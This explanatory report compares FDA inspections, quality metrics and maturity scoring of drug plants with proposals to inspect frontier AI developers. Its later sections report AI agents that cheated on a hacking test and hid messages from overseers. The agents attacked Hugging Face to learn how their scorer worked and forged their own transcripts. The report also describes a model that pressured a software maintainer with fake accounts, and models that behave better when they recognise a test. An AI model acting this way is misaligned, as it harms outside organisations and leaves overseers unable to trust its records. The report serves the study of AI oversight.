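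Failed inspections made almost no difference to whether pharmacies bought a drug. The share of pharmacies buying a drug rose by 2.1 percentage points after its plant passed an inspection and by 2.0 points after its plant failed one. But Ishitani counts a VAI as a failure, though FDA considers such plants acceptable and a buyer could reasonably ignore one. Counting only OAIs as failures is the more important test, and it gave much the same result.

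The estimates rule out a response to inspections more than 60% as large as the response to a recall, but they are not precise enough to show that buyers ignore inspections completely. They are still consistent with a fall of about a quarter in the share of pharmacies buying a drug.

Ishitani attributes this to buyers caring more about reliable supply than about quality itself. A recall leaves them with empty shelves and stock to trace, while a failed inspection often has no effect on them. Buyers' manuals for suppliers describe scoring manufacturers on past recalls, product availability and delivery times, but don't otherwise mention quality. Recalls for poor manufacturing practice or lack of sterility also reduced purchases more than recalls for contamination or harm to patients did.

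Buyers may also have trouble using inspection results. FDA's public reports name the plant but not its drugs, and Galdin found that even wholesalers often can't tell which plant made a drug. Ishitani thinks large buyers know about serious failures, because the trade press covers these failures and they can endanger government contracts. Both could be true if buyers hear about a failure but can't match it to every product they stock.

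Manufacturers make nearly all recall decisions themselves. If a firm loses many of its customers for years after a recall but few after an OAI, it has a reason to keep quiet about a doubtful batch. Ishitani treats drugs without a recall as high-quality, but some may come from firms that were less willing to admit a fault.

### Competition and recalls

Recalled drugs had more manufacturers than drugs with no recall (an average of 12.4, compared with 10.7) and were cheaper (a median of 41 cents a unit, compared with 76 cents). This fits the idea that price competition leads firms to skimp on quality. But recalled drugs also had about four times as many prescriptions and were nearly twice as likely to be injectables, which are harder to make. These averages can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of volume and manufacturing difficulty.

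Competition also determines whether punishing a bad supplier helps patients. In markets with more than ten manufacturers, rivals more than made up for the recalled drug's lost sales. In markets with fewer manufacturers, total prescriptions fell by 7%, and the chance of a national shortage rose by 41%. Across all markets, the share of patients who weren't taking their medicine as prescribed rose by 4% to 5%, perhaps because some pharmacies had run out.

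To estimate how much buyers will pay for reliability, Ishitani built a model in which buyers score each bid on price and the supplier's recall record. Buyers treated a recalled drug as if its price were 13% higher, which means they would pay about 2% more for each 10% reduction in the probability of a future recall. They therefore reward one aspect of quality, but mainly after a recall. In the model, penalizing recalls this way raises the share of drugs without a recall by 27% compared with buyers who look only at price.

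### The numbers FDA wanted

FDA hoped to spot trouble earlier by collecting quality metrics, numbers that many plants already use to monitor themselves. It had announced a plan for more modern, risk-based oversight in 2004. The 2012 law gave it a legal basis for collecting the data by letting it demand records without a visit. In 2013, while looking for the causes of shortages, FDA asked for public comments on metrics.

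In July 2015, FDA proposed a mandatory program with four main metrics. The formulas for the first three below come from the revised version, *Submission of Quality Metrics Data* (2016). A "lot" is a batch.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lot acceptance rate | Lots accepted ÷ lots started | 190 of 200 lots = 95% |
| Product quality complaint rate | Quality complaints ÷ doses distributed | 30 complaints about 15 million tablets = 2 per million |
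| Invalidated out-of-specification rate | Failing test results blamed on measurement error ÷ all failing test results | 2 of 4 results = 50% |
| On-time product review rate | Annual product reviews finished on time ÷ reviews due | 18 of 20 reviews = 90% |

The third example comes from the slides for FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry* (2016). A laboratory runs eight tests on stored samples, gets four failing results and decides after investigation that two were measurement errors. The other two are real failures, so 25% of the tests found a problem with the drug. A laboratory that blames many failures on its own measurements is either making many testing mistakes or dismissing real failures.

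Even a simple metric like the number of quality complaints needs detailed rules. FDA preferred to count the same complaint from five customers as five complaints, but from five departments of one customer as one. A complaint also had to concern a possible failure to meet the drug's specifications. By that definition, a patient's report that a grape-flavored medicine doesn't taste right would count, but a preference for cherry would not.

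The metrics probably would not have exposed the contaminated valsartan, because the third one does not count failing results that a plant leaves out of its records or peaks that it dismisses as noise.

### Why the program stalled

FDA had received 79 comments on the 2015 draft by the following year, according to RAPS's *FDA to Revise Draft Guidance on Quality Metrics Data* (2016). Companies objected to having to collect data for each product from several plants, some of which might belong to contractors. They also questioned the definitions and FDA's legal power to require reporting.

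FDA responded in November 2016 with a revised draft that made reporting voluntary, dropped the on-time review rate and three optional metrics, and let companies report by plant instead of by product. FDA argued that plants already gathered most of the data for their annual product reviews, and it promised not to punish errors made in good faith. ISPE, the industry's engineering society, thanked FDA for these changes in its 53-page *FDA revised Quality Metrics Draft Guidance comments*.

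Once the program became voluntary, the plants that most need watching were probably the least likely to report. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants are poorly run. If half of the sound plants report but only a tenth of the poor ones do, FDA gets data from 400 sound plants and 20 poor ones. Poor plants would then be about 5% of the plants reporting, instead of 20%. FDA acknowledged in the draft that voluntary reports might not represent the industry and might not be enough to meet the program's goals.

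FDA offered some rewards for taking part, including less frequent inspections and a place on a public list of companies that reported. The list would not have shown how good each company's numbers were, so it would have been little help to a hospital choosing a supplier. Commenters wanted stronger incentives, a clearer idea of how the agency would use the data, and a pilot first.

FDA announced two pilots in June 2018. In one, its staff toured 14 plants around the world to see how they used metrics. In the other, companies presented their systems to FDA and could try submitting data. FDA reported the results in a notice in the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal.

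The pilots exposed basic faults in two of the formulas. A plant that starts 20 lots in a quarter but accepts 24, because it is clearing a backlog from the quarter before, has a lot acceptance rate of 120%. If it starts no lots while it services its equipment, the formula divides by zero. The complaint rate is likewise inflated or undefined when a company ships little or nothing of a product that patients are still using.

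FDA also found that lot acceptance and invalidated test results varied too little to be informative and could signal problems that didn't exist. For example, if 1,000 equally good plants each start 100 lots a quarter and reject 2% of them on average, about 50 plants will reject five or more in any one quarter by chance. FDA could waste many inspections looking for the reason. Pilot participants advised FDA against both metrics, and an agency official admitted that some of its proposals were "not the best", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Lauds St. Gallen's Findings On 10 Metrics For Ensuring Drug Quality* (2018).

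Comparing plants is difficult even when the formulas work. A plant making sterile injections may reject more lots than one making simple tablets and still be better run. A plant that installs more sensitive test equipment may also find more failures at first, so its numbers would get worse even though its medicine was getting safer. FDA's answer was to let companies explain unusual results in a comment of up to 300 words.

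Plants could also game the metrics. A plant that accepts 190 of 200 lots could raise its rate from 95% to 98% by releasing six of the ten doubtful lots it would otherwise reject, which would make the medicine worse. It could also blame more failures on the customer's storage, or make it harder for customers to complain. FDA investigators routinely review the underlying records during inspections, which partly guards against gaming but makes the metrics' reliability depend on the same inspections they were supposed to help direct.

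### The 2022 redesign

In March 2022, FDA proposed letting each plant choose its own metrics, with at least one from each of four areas. The plant would explain how it calculated them. The notice lists 17 possible metrics. The examples below use one from each area, with invented numbers.

| Area | Metric | Possible calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Right-first-time rate | Lots made without a deviation ÷ lots attempted | 170 of 200 = 85% |
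| Quality system | Repeat deviation rate | Deviations with a recurring cause ÷ all deviations | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| Laboratory | Adherence to lead time | Tests finished on schedule ÷ tests due | 450 of 500 = 90% |
| Supply chain | On-time in-full rate | Orders delivered complete and on schedule ÷ all orders | 285 of 300 = 95% |

Some of the new options could reveal a problem before a plant has to reject anything. One is process capability, which compares the variation in a product with the limits it has to meet. A common version is

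capability = distance from the average to the nearer limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose two plants make a tablet that must contain between 95 and 105 mg of its active ingredient. Both plants' tablets average 100 mg, and the variation follows a normal curve. If the first plant's standard deviation is 1 mg, its capability is 5 ÷ 3, or 1.67, and fewer than one tablet in a million falls outside the limits. If the second plant's standard deviation is 2 mg, its capability is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and about one tablet in 80 falls outside. Both plants might pass most of their batch tests, because a laboratory tests so few tablets, but only the first meets 1.33, FDA's example of a threshold.

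The redesign addressed the complaint that one set of metrics can't suit every kind of factory by letting each plant choose its own, but this made plants even harder to compare. FDA can't rank two plants if one reports its right-first-time rate and the other its process capability. It could still track each plant over time, and a drop in the right-first-time rate from 85% to 60% would be a reason to contact the plant. But managers will be tempted to choose metrics that make their plants look good.

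Comments on the plan were somewhat friendlier than before, according to RAPS's *Back to the drawing board*. BIO, the biotechnology trade group, still objected that companies would define their metrics too differently, that FDA hadn't made clear how it would use them, and that it might misread them without context.

The program then seems to have stopped. In August 2026, FDA's *Quality Metrics for Drug Manufacturing* still said the agency was "proposing to develop and implement" it, and listed no step after the 2022 request for comments. Eleven years after the first draft, plants don't have to report any of these metrics to FDA. The mandatory version was unpopular and legally contested, the voluntary one would have produced unrepresentative data, and the flexible one would have produced data that FDA couldn't compare.

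### Do the metrics predict defects?

FDA proposed its first metrics without providing scientific evidence for its choice, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Shaping the Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Quality*. In 2016 FDA began funding researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, who already had a large dataset on how drug plants perform, with a one-year grant that it later extended to three years.

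The researchers identified ten useful metrics. Plants that scored well on them also tended to have effective quality systems and do well as businesses, while plants that scored poorly tended to have manufacturing problems. In the second year, Friedli, Köhler and colleagues tested their model of a well-run plant against companies' internal compliance findings and FDA's inspection outcomes (*FDA Quality Metrics Research Final Report Year 2*, 2018).

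*Analysis of the effects of Operational Excellence implementation on Inspection Outcomes* (Eich and Friedli, 2021) developed this further with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result. Plants with more advanced management practices were more likely to do well in FDA inspections, and the link was stronger for quality management. But the sample was small and had too many European plants to represent the industry.

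This makes it plausible that management practices could help FDA decide where to inspect. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the medicine, because the outcome is an inspection grade. Investigators look for written procedures, trained staff and careful follow-up, which are also signs of advanced management. A well-organized plant would therefore tend to score well on both management and inspections, even if its tablets were no better than other plants'.

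A larger study, *Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, 2022), used a different outcome, reliable delivery, which matters for shortages. It surveyed more than 200 plants and found that those with better quality practices also delivered more reliably. But the plants volunteered and rated their own practices, and a manager who rates practices generously may also be generous about delivery.

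None of these results shows that the metrics predict defective drugs. To find out, FDA would need to collect metrics from a representative group of plants and compare them with later recalls, complaints and laboratory tests, adjusting for each plant's products and inspection record. FDA already has the inspection grade, which had some predictive value for device recalls, so a metric is worth collecting only if it adds predictive value beyond the grade.

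### Scoring how well a plant is run

While the metrics program stalled, FDA developed a second approach called quality management maturity (QMM), a voluntary score for how far a plant's quality practices go beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the metrics, which a plant calculates itself, the score is a judgment by outsiders who question the plant's managers and staff.

*Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the first trials, which ran from October 2020 to March 2022. One contractor assessed seven American plants that make finished drugs, using 24 questions and asking the plants to score themselves first. Another assessed eight foreign plants that make active ingredients, using 66 questions and no self-assessment. All the assessments took place online because of the pandemic. Participants estimated that they each spent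 about 100 hours.

Scoring was harder than FDA had hoped. The contractors allowed 15 minutes per question, which was often not enough. Some topics came up under several headings and could count more than once. Assessors sometimes asked leading questions or struggled to apply the scoring guide, and when they disagreed they settled on a score by consensus. Nevertheless, an advisory committee voted 9–0 in November 2022 for FDA to establish a program.

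FDA then wrote a standard set of questions in five areas, which it tried on nine plants in 2024. Three assessors spent up to five days on each plant and scored it on a five-level scale. One question is how the plant uses risk management to make decisions. A plant that doesn't consider risk is at level 1, one that considers it inconsistently is at level 2, and one that does so systematically in commercial manufacturing is at level 3. A level 4 plant does this at every stage of a product's life, and a level 5 plant has "optimized" it. The lower levels are fairly easy to tell apart, but distinguishing level 4 from level 5 depends heavily on the assessor's opinion.

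| Practice area | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Business continuity | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Advanced pharmaceutical quality system | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Technical excellence | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Twum concludes that the assessments found measurable differences between plants and between practice areas. The differences between plants were much larger, with overall averages ranging from 2.4 to 4.6. The same two plants had the two lowest scores in all five areas. Perhaps good management improves every area at once. A good or bad first impression of a plant could also have produced this pattern, because the same three people scored every area.

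Separating plants by score doesn't show that the scores predict quality, and FDA doesn't claim that it does. Assessors could also rank plants reliably by how confidently their managers speak, even if confidence had nothing to do with the quality of the drugs. Maguire and colleagues stress that an assessment "will not evaluate product quality", although they expect high-scoring plants to have fewer quality-related disruptions.

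Nine plants are far too few to test that expectation. If one plant in ten has a serious disruption each year, FDA would expect about one disruption a year among the nine, and it couldn't learn much from which plant had it. The plants also had to volunteer and have an inspection classification of NAI or VAI, so the program can't show how the worst plants would score. FDA could more easily check whether the scores are consistent by sending two teams to assess the same plant independently and comparing their results.

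A second group of assessments was due to run from September 2025 to April 2026. In a February 2026 Federal Register notice, FDA invited up to nine more plants to join a third group. The assessors don't include the staff who check GMP compliance, which should make managers more willing to discuss their weaknesses. Each plant gets a report with suggestions, chooses at least one improvement to work on, and discusses its progress with FDA about three and six months later.

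The assessments may be useful even if the scores mean little. Participants in the earlier trials said the assessors had found weaknesses that their own audits and FDA inspections had missed. But these are the opinions of volunteers who had just spent about 100 hours on the exercise, and FDA hasn't shown that the plants' products or deliveries improved afterwards.

### Making a good score pay

A maturity score can reward a manufacturer only if buyers see it and act on it. At an FDA workshop in 2022, 99% of more than 400 people polled said that drug buyers should consider the maturity of the manufacturing plant. Ishitani's results are a reason to doubt that buyers would, because they could already see inspection grades for free and seem to have done little with them. The people polled also didn't have to pay a higher price to support the idea.

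Publishing ratings for patients would probably do even less by itself. A patient who learns who made a drug only after buying it can't use the manufacturer's rating to choose. Pharmacy chains also generally contract with one supplier for each generic, so a patient who wanted a better-rated version might have to find another pharmacy. Public ratings would have to work mainly by embarrassing chains into choosing better suppliers.

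The scores might interest professional buyers more if FDA could show that they predict supply interruptions, since buyers already pay for reliability. A hospital that expects a low-scoring supplier to fail twice as often has a reason to pay a higher-scoring one a little more. Without that evidence, a high score may be worth no more to a buyer than a clean inspection.

The government could also pay for reliability directly. In April 2024, the US health department proposed programs that would make manufacturing quality more transparent and subsidize reliable drugs. Ishitani expects the transparency to change little, because large buyers already track recalls and supply problems. In a simulation of one version of the subsidy, the share of drugs without a recall rose by 24%, but prices rose by 29%. The median generic cost 70 cents a unit, so its price would rise by about 20 cents.

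The simulation also shows why a subsidy could backfire. The least reliable manufacturers bear most of the losses, and many would probably leave the market. Patients would be better off without some of them, but the remaining suppliers would face less competition and would have to make up the shortfall when one of their plants stopped production. Tying the subsidy to maturity scores would carry the same risk, and FDA doesn't yet know whether the subsidy would drive out the plants that patients are better off without.

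## How inspecting an AI developer resembles and differs from inspecting a drug factory

FDA's maturity assessors score a drug plant by questioning its managers and staff, without testing its drugs. An inspector of a frontier AI developer would similarly examine how the company trains, guards and uses its models, and what it does when one misbehaves. By contrast, outside researchers until recently mostly tested the models themselves for dangerous abilities and loopholes, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

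### What an inspector would examine

The inspector would probably start with safety procedures. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. An inspector could pick one recent model and check whether the company ran every promised test on the version it released, and whether somebody followed up the bad results. This is much like asking a drug laboratory what happened to its failing test results.

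Security at an AI developer includes keeping thieves out, but it increasingly also includes containing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are meant to be sealed off from other systems. In July 2026, agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

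Internal use matters because staff can run a model long before the public does, and some models are never released. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An inspector would want to know what such models can access and who reads the logs of their actions.

Incident records would show how often models broke the rules, how long the company took to notice, and whether the same cause recurred. METR wants developers to log these incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across the major companies.

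Finally, staff can tell an inspector what the documents leave out, such as which tests the company rushed before a launch. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

### The rules so far

Three American states have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties. The European Union's AI Act also covers the most capable general-purpose models.

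| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Every year from 2028 |
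| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can evaluate models |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model through its interface or source code, and appoint outside experts. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions don't expressly let officials enter a developer's offices, whereas FDA investigators can enter an American drug plant.

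New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and much less for the largest.

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This seems right for American law, though the EU Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. An auditor who can only hold a company to its own framework has little ground to object when the framework is weak.

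Congress hasn't passed an equivalent law, but the federal government has still held back models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable from the public for weeks in 2026, and OpenAI delayed ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough.

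In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would put independent evaluators inside AI labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Evaluators based inside a company would be more like the bank examiners who work full-time at the largest banks than like an FDA investigator who visits for a week or two. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was not well received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

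### License the model or supervise the company

People who want an "FDA for AI" are usually thinking of the FDA's drug approvals, not its factory inspections. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* collects examples. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that independent experts should audit whether models meet stated safety thresholds.

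The best argument for licensing is that it gives companies a reason to produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. A drug company can't sell its drug unless it satisfies the FDA, while a rich technology company that breaks a rule often pays a fine it can budget for.

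*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier models badly. The paper defines approval regulation as a minimum standard of experiments plus a license that depends on the results. One problem is defining the product. A tablet is the same in every pharmacy, while a model's abilities can change when its developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools. Another problem is that nobody can reliably estimate how likely many of the harms are. The risks may also spread from one place to another. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but an AI system can harm organizations that aren't using it, as with Hugging Face, which hadn't asked OpenAI's agents to do anything.

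These objections are weaker against inspecting the company, because an inspector can check who reads the logs without first deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. (This is Dean Ball, a policy analyst, not the George Ball of the device study.) The July attack supports their case, because a license to release a model would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

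Deciding which companies to cover is hard. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no customers would fall below New York's revenue threshold, however dangerous its models were.

Without licensing, inspections also put less pressure on companies. Drug makers fear an OAI ("official action indicated") classification partly because it can delay new approvals. An inspector of AI developers couldn't threaten such a delay if companies didn't need approval for their next model.

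### The Hugging Face attack as a for-cause inspection

The closest thing so far to a for-cause inspection of an AI developer came after the July attack. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them set up the message board. By July 11, hundreds were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

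On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The terms differed from those of an FDA inspection in almost every way.

| | FDA for-cause inspection | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Invitation |
| Scope | FDA decides | Dates set by OpenAI, seven agreed questions |
| Time on site | Often one to two weeks | Six days over three visits |
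| Records | Investigators ask for what they want to see | Datasets that OpenAI assembled, with more on request |
| Publication | FDA removes trade secrets | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Outcome | A grade, and penalties if needed | A public report |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of everything they did, and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been using the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though they recognized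 that the attack was outside their task.

The agents also developed a way to forge their own records, by making a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained some of this "spoofing". In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small, obvious tests of the method, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. This differs from the Indian drug plants, where workers forged records to fool the inspector, because here the product itself had learned to forge them.

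At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample is likely to miss agents that used the board for something else. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that had written them. This showed that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The check is worth copying because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the records are complete.

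Reading the records was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so METR had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. This is a little like a drug inspector asking a plant's workers to summarize the evidence against them. METR found that the agents doing the analysis made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and it couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The investigators didn't take a fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for this work, so they depended on the company for their tools as well as the records.

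The agreed questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. An FDA investigator would care most about those subjects. METR used OpenAI's records to examine the agents, which is like using a factory's records to examine its product. It learned a great deal about why the agents attacked but much less about why nobody stopped them. OpenAI investigated the safeguards itself and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Sun Pharma likewise chose the reviewers for its exempted drugs.

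METR could also examine only a narrow period, which ended on July 13. It couldn't examine the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but says that some of its drafting decisions were affected by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't have that worry, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

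### The dismissed researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

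The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged others from speaking freely.

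Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has good reason to punish someone who leaks its secrets, and a leak can do harm even if it is called safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now be unsure how much they can safely tell an evaluator. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's whistleblower protections may help employees who report a danger, but it is less clear that they would cover a dispute over what an employee told an invited evaluator.

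In November, OpenAI announced a more regular arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside organizations that will work with OpenAI. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers can learn from the refusal.

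The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. According to NPR, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of the promise but is glad of it because OpenAI set it up voluntarily.

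### Standards and outcomes

GMP inspectors check a plant against rules that regulators have refined for decades. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Evaluators would also lack standards for much of what they would want to judge. For example, nobody has established how many of an agent's logs a person should read, or how much misbehavior in training is too much.

Inspectors could instead judge each company against its own framework, but then they couldn't compare companies. FDA faced the same problem in 2022 when it proposed letting plants choose their own quality metrics. Companies can also rewrite a framework that becomes inconvenient. ARI says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

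Good procedures might not be enough. Huahai's chemists made a carcinogen by following the company's valsartan process as intended. AI developers understand much less about how training shapes a model's behavior than chemists do about reactions, so a careful company could more easily produce a dangerous model without breaking any of its rules. AI inspectors are at the least disadvantage compared with drug inspectors in computer security, where they can borrow established practice on passwords, permissions and isolated networks. A competent security inspector might well have asked why sealed-off agents shared a package store.

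It would also be hard to show that inspecting AI developers works. The device study could draw on thousands of inspections and recalls. Suppose inspectors audit eight AI developers a year and give half of them a good grade. Within a year, a serious incident follows 20% of the good grades and 40% of the bad ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, researchers would need about 160 audits, which would take 20 years. By then the companies and their methods would have changed greatly. The worst outcomes people fear from AI may also never have happened before, so researchers would have no cases of them to count.

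Minor incidents are common enough to count, but as with recalls, a company that looks harder will report more of them. The state laws' deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days won't fix this, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was under way. Inspectors could get a fairer count by drawing a random sample of logs at every company and searching them the same way.

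### Familiar inspectors and forewarned models

At medical device plants, recalls were 21% more frequent after an investigator's second visit than after the first. FDA could respond by sending a different investigator. Rotating auditors would be much harder in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and a few organizations qualified to examine them. If there were four of each, and each organization audited a new developer every year, none would have a new developer left to audit after four years. METR was due back at OpenAI within months of its August report.

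Familiarity has advantages too, especially with a subject this complicated. On their first two visits, METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned that it was the name of an agent, one of the main organizers of the cheating. Sending new people each time would have lost much of what the team had learned. Replacing some members of a team each year would make more sense than replacing the whole organization.

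Money may threaten an evaluator's independence more than friendship does. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable. OpenAI's rules for the program include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help if the cooling-off periods are long enough.

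A company that knows when inspectors are coming can tidy up first, as Indian drug plants did. Evaluators who can talk freely only to approved staff are unlikely to find anything the company didn't expect. An AI model, unlike a tablet, may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), for example, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognizing a test, or both.

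The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests and in 10% of all others, and it recognizes eight tests out of ten. It will misbehave in 2.8% of tests (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%), less than a third of its rate on real tasks.

Awareness of being evaluated sometimes makes behavior worse. The AI agents in ExploitGym attacked another company's computers to find out how they would be scored. Restaurants in Florida responded less drastically to inspection, paying most attention to the rules their usual inspector enforced.

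The best counterpart to a surprise inspection is probably to examine what models did in ordinary work, before anyone announced a test. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Checking this requires records that only the company has, which is a strong reason to let inspectors inside.

### Stopping a leading developer

The FDA found it hard to shut out Intas because one Intas plant made half of the country's cisplatin. A regulator might find it easier to shut out an AI developer, since most users could switch to a competitor's model. According to Cato, the US government was willing to keep a leading model from the public for weeks.

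But competitors need enough computers to take on the extra customers. If one of three developers of equal size stopped serving the public, the other two would each need 50% more capacity. Businesses that had built their software around that developer's model would need time to adapt, and the developer itself would lose ground to rivals, including foreign ones. The more people depend on a developer, the more likely a regulator is to make exceptions for it, as FDA did for scarce drugs.

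A regulator could avoid some of this by stopping new work while leaving existing products on sale. Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Customers would keep the models they already had, as patients keep their medicines when FDA refuses a new generic from a troubled plant. Stopping new work could also address dangers from developers' internal use of their models, which a ban on sales would not.

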